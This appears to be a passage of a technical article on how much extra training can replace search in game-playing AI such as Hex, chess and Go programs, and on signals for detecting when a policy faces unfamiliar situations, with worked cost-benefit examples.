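The researchers tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. After learning from about 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without doing any search itself. Training it on how often the search had visited each move, rather than only on the chosen move, made it about 50 Elo points stronger, probably because the visit counts show when two moves are almost equally good.

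Search guided by this network won 97% of games against the plain search. In later rounds of expert iteration, the apprentice alone comfortably beat earlier experts that searched. As the apprentice's first choices improve, a search of the same quality has less to correct, so the value of computation falls. This applies mainly to the kinds of positions that came up in training, since the apprentice has no search results to learn from for other kinds.

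Braun tried three ways to search less during chess training when the network was already confident, and none worked well. One stopped the search once most visits had gone to a single move, but this did not reliably show that the search had finished. Another predicted how much search each position needed. For about the same computation, its results were closer to those of a much deeper search, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 points weaker. Braun suspects that the short searches mostly repeated the network's existing predictions. A search that isn't worth the computation for choosing the current move may still be worth it for training the network.

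The third method, which stopped searches while they were running, skipped about 14% of the simulations. It shortened the training cycle by only about 3%, because the program was already searching and training at the same time.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace. Jones trained about 200 Hex networks with different amounts of computation, then varied the size of their searches on a 9-by-9 board. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single network evaluation. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. The likely explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve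 the policy across all positions.

Suppose training a program takes 1 unit of computation. Training it ten times as long takes another 9 units and saves 14/15 of the search, so it reduces total computation if the original program would spend more than about 9.6 units on search over its lifetime. Longer training is therefore better for a program that makes millions of routine decisions, while one that makes a few important decisions should rely more on search.

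How much search extra training can replace probably depends on the game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also grew predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but more slowly than in Jones's small-board Hex. For language models, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) described the evidence that training can substitute for search as limited, because the experiments take so much computation. Jones's networks also played the game they had trained on, so extra training may replace much less search in unfamiliar positions.

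### Can a policy tell that it is out of its depth?

The simplest warning sign is a policy that spreads its probability over many moves. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −sum over moves a of π(a | s) · log₂ π(a | s).

In the queen-trap example, the probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give an entropy of 1.30 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three moves. A player who searched whenever entropy was high would have checked the pawn capture. But if the policy had given the capture 0.98 and the other moves 0.01 each, the entropy would have been only 0.16 bits, and the same player would not have checked the capture, even though the trap was still there.

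Entropy can also be high when no search is needed, such as when two moves win equally easily and each gets half the probability. Lan and colleagues found that using the top move's probability, adjusted to better reflect how often that move was right, saved a moderate amount of search but left a lot of room for improvement. Robot policies have a similar problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that many produce very different actions from one moment to the next, which makes failures harder to detect.

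Another possible sign is disagreement between the policy and the value function. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures it as

D = sum over moves a of π_p(a) · log(π_p(a) / π_v(a)),

where π_p is the network's policy and π_v is a policy that takes its value estimates into account. D is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge.

Disagreement between the policy and the value function could be a useful signal in new situations. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position. The value function made larger errors in positions that training had rarely or never reached, and it often predicted a loss when the policy had picked a winning move. However, disagreement does not show which of the two is wrong. The value function was wrong in those positions,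 but the policy was usually wrong in the puzzles where Leela's network found the right move and then dropped it.

Intuition and lookahead can also agree on a mistake. Both favored the pawn capture in the queen trap, and KataGo predicted a near-certain win until shortly before it lost a circular group. Neither entropy nor disagreement reliably detects such confident errors.

Novelty detectors compare the current input, or the network's activations, with those from training. In principle, they could flag an unfamiliar situation even when the network's confidence is high. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measured how well five of them predicted the failures of the robot policy π0.5, which succeeded in 40.3% of trials. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 0.50.

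| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Clustering | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random network distillation | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| LogpZO | 0.62 | 0.67 |

All the detectors did better than guessing, but not by much, and the one that did best on new tasks did worst on familiar ones. One reason may be that a policy can succeed on an unfamiliar input or fail on a familiar one. In board games, almost every position after the opening is new, so a detector would also have to learn which differences matter, such as the single stone that decides whether KataGo faces a circular group.

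Rare failures make detection even harder. Suppose the policy fails in 50 of 1,000 trials, and a detector catches 70% of the failures but raises a false alarm in 30% of the successes. The detector will catch 35 failures and raise 285 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine will be real.

### Searching always, sometimes or never

Whether such a detector is good enough depends on the costs of search and failure. Suppose one search costs 1 unit, the policy alone would fail in one of every 1,000 decisions, search would prevent every failure, and the detector has the same error rates as before. The average net benefit per decision, compared with never searching, is then as follows.

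| Cost of one failure | Search every time | Search only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 9.00 | 6.70 |

When failures do little harm, the policy should act alone. The detector is most useful when avoiding one failure is worth between about 430 and 2,330 searches. Above that range, searching every time is better, because the failures the detector misses outweigh the searches it saves. The detector is less useful against an opponent who can choose positions it doesn't flag.

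A system may not be able to search every time. At nine frames a second, the longest search in the real-time games takes 444 milliseconds, which may be too slow in an emergency even if the search finds a better action. The search in those games also relies on a perfect simulator, which a robot in an unfamiliar place rarely has. If the robot's model is unreliable there, an alarm may be more useful as a signal to stop or ask a person for help than as a reason to look further ahead.
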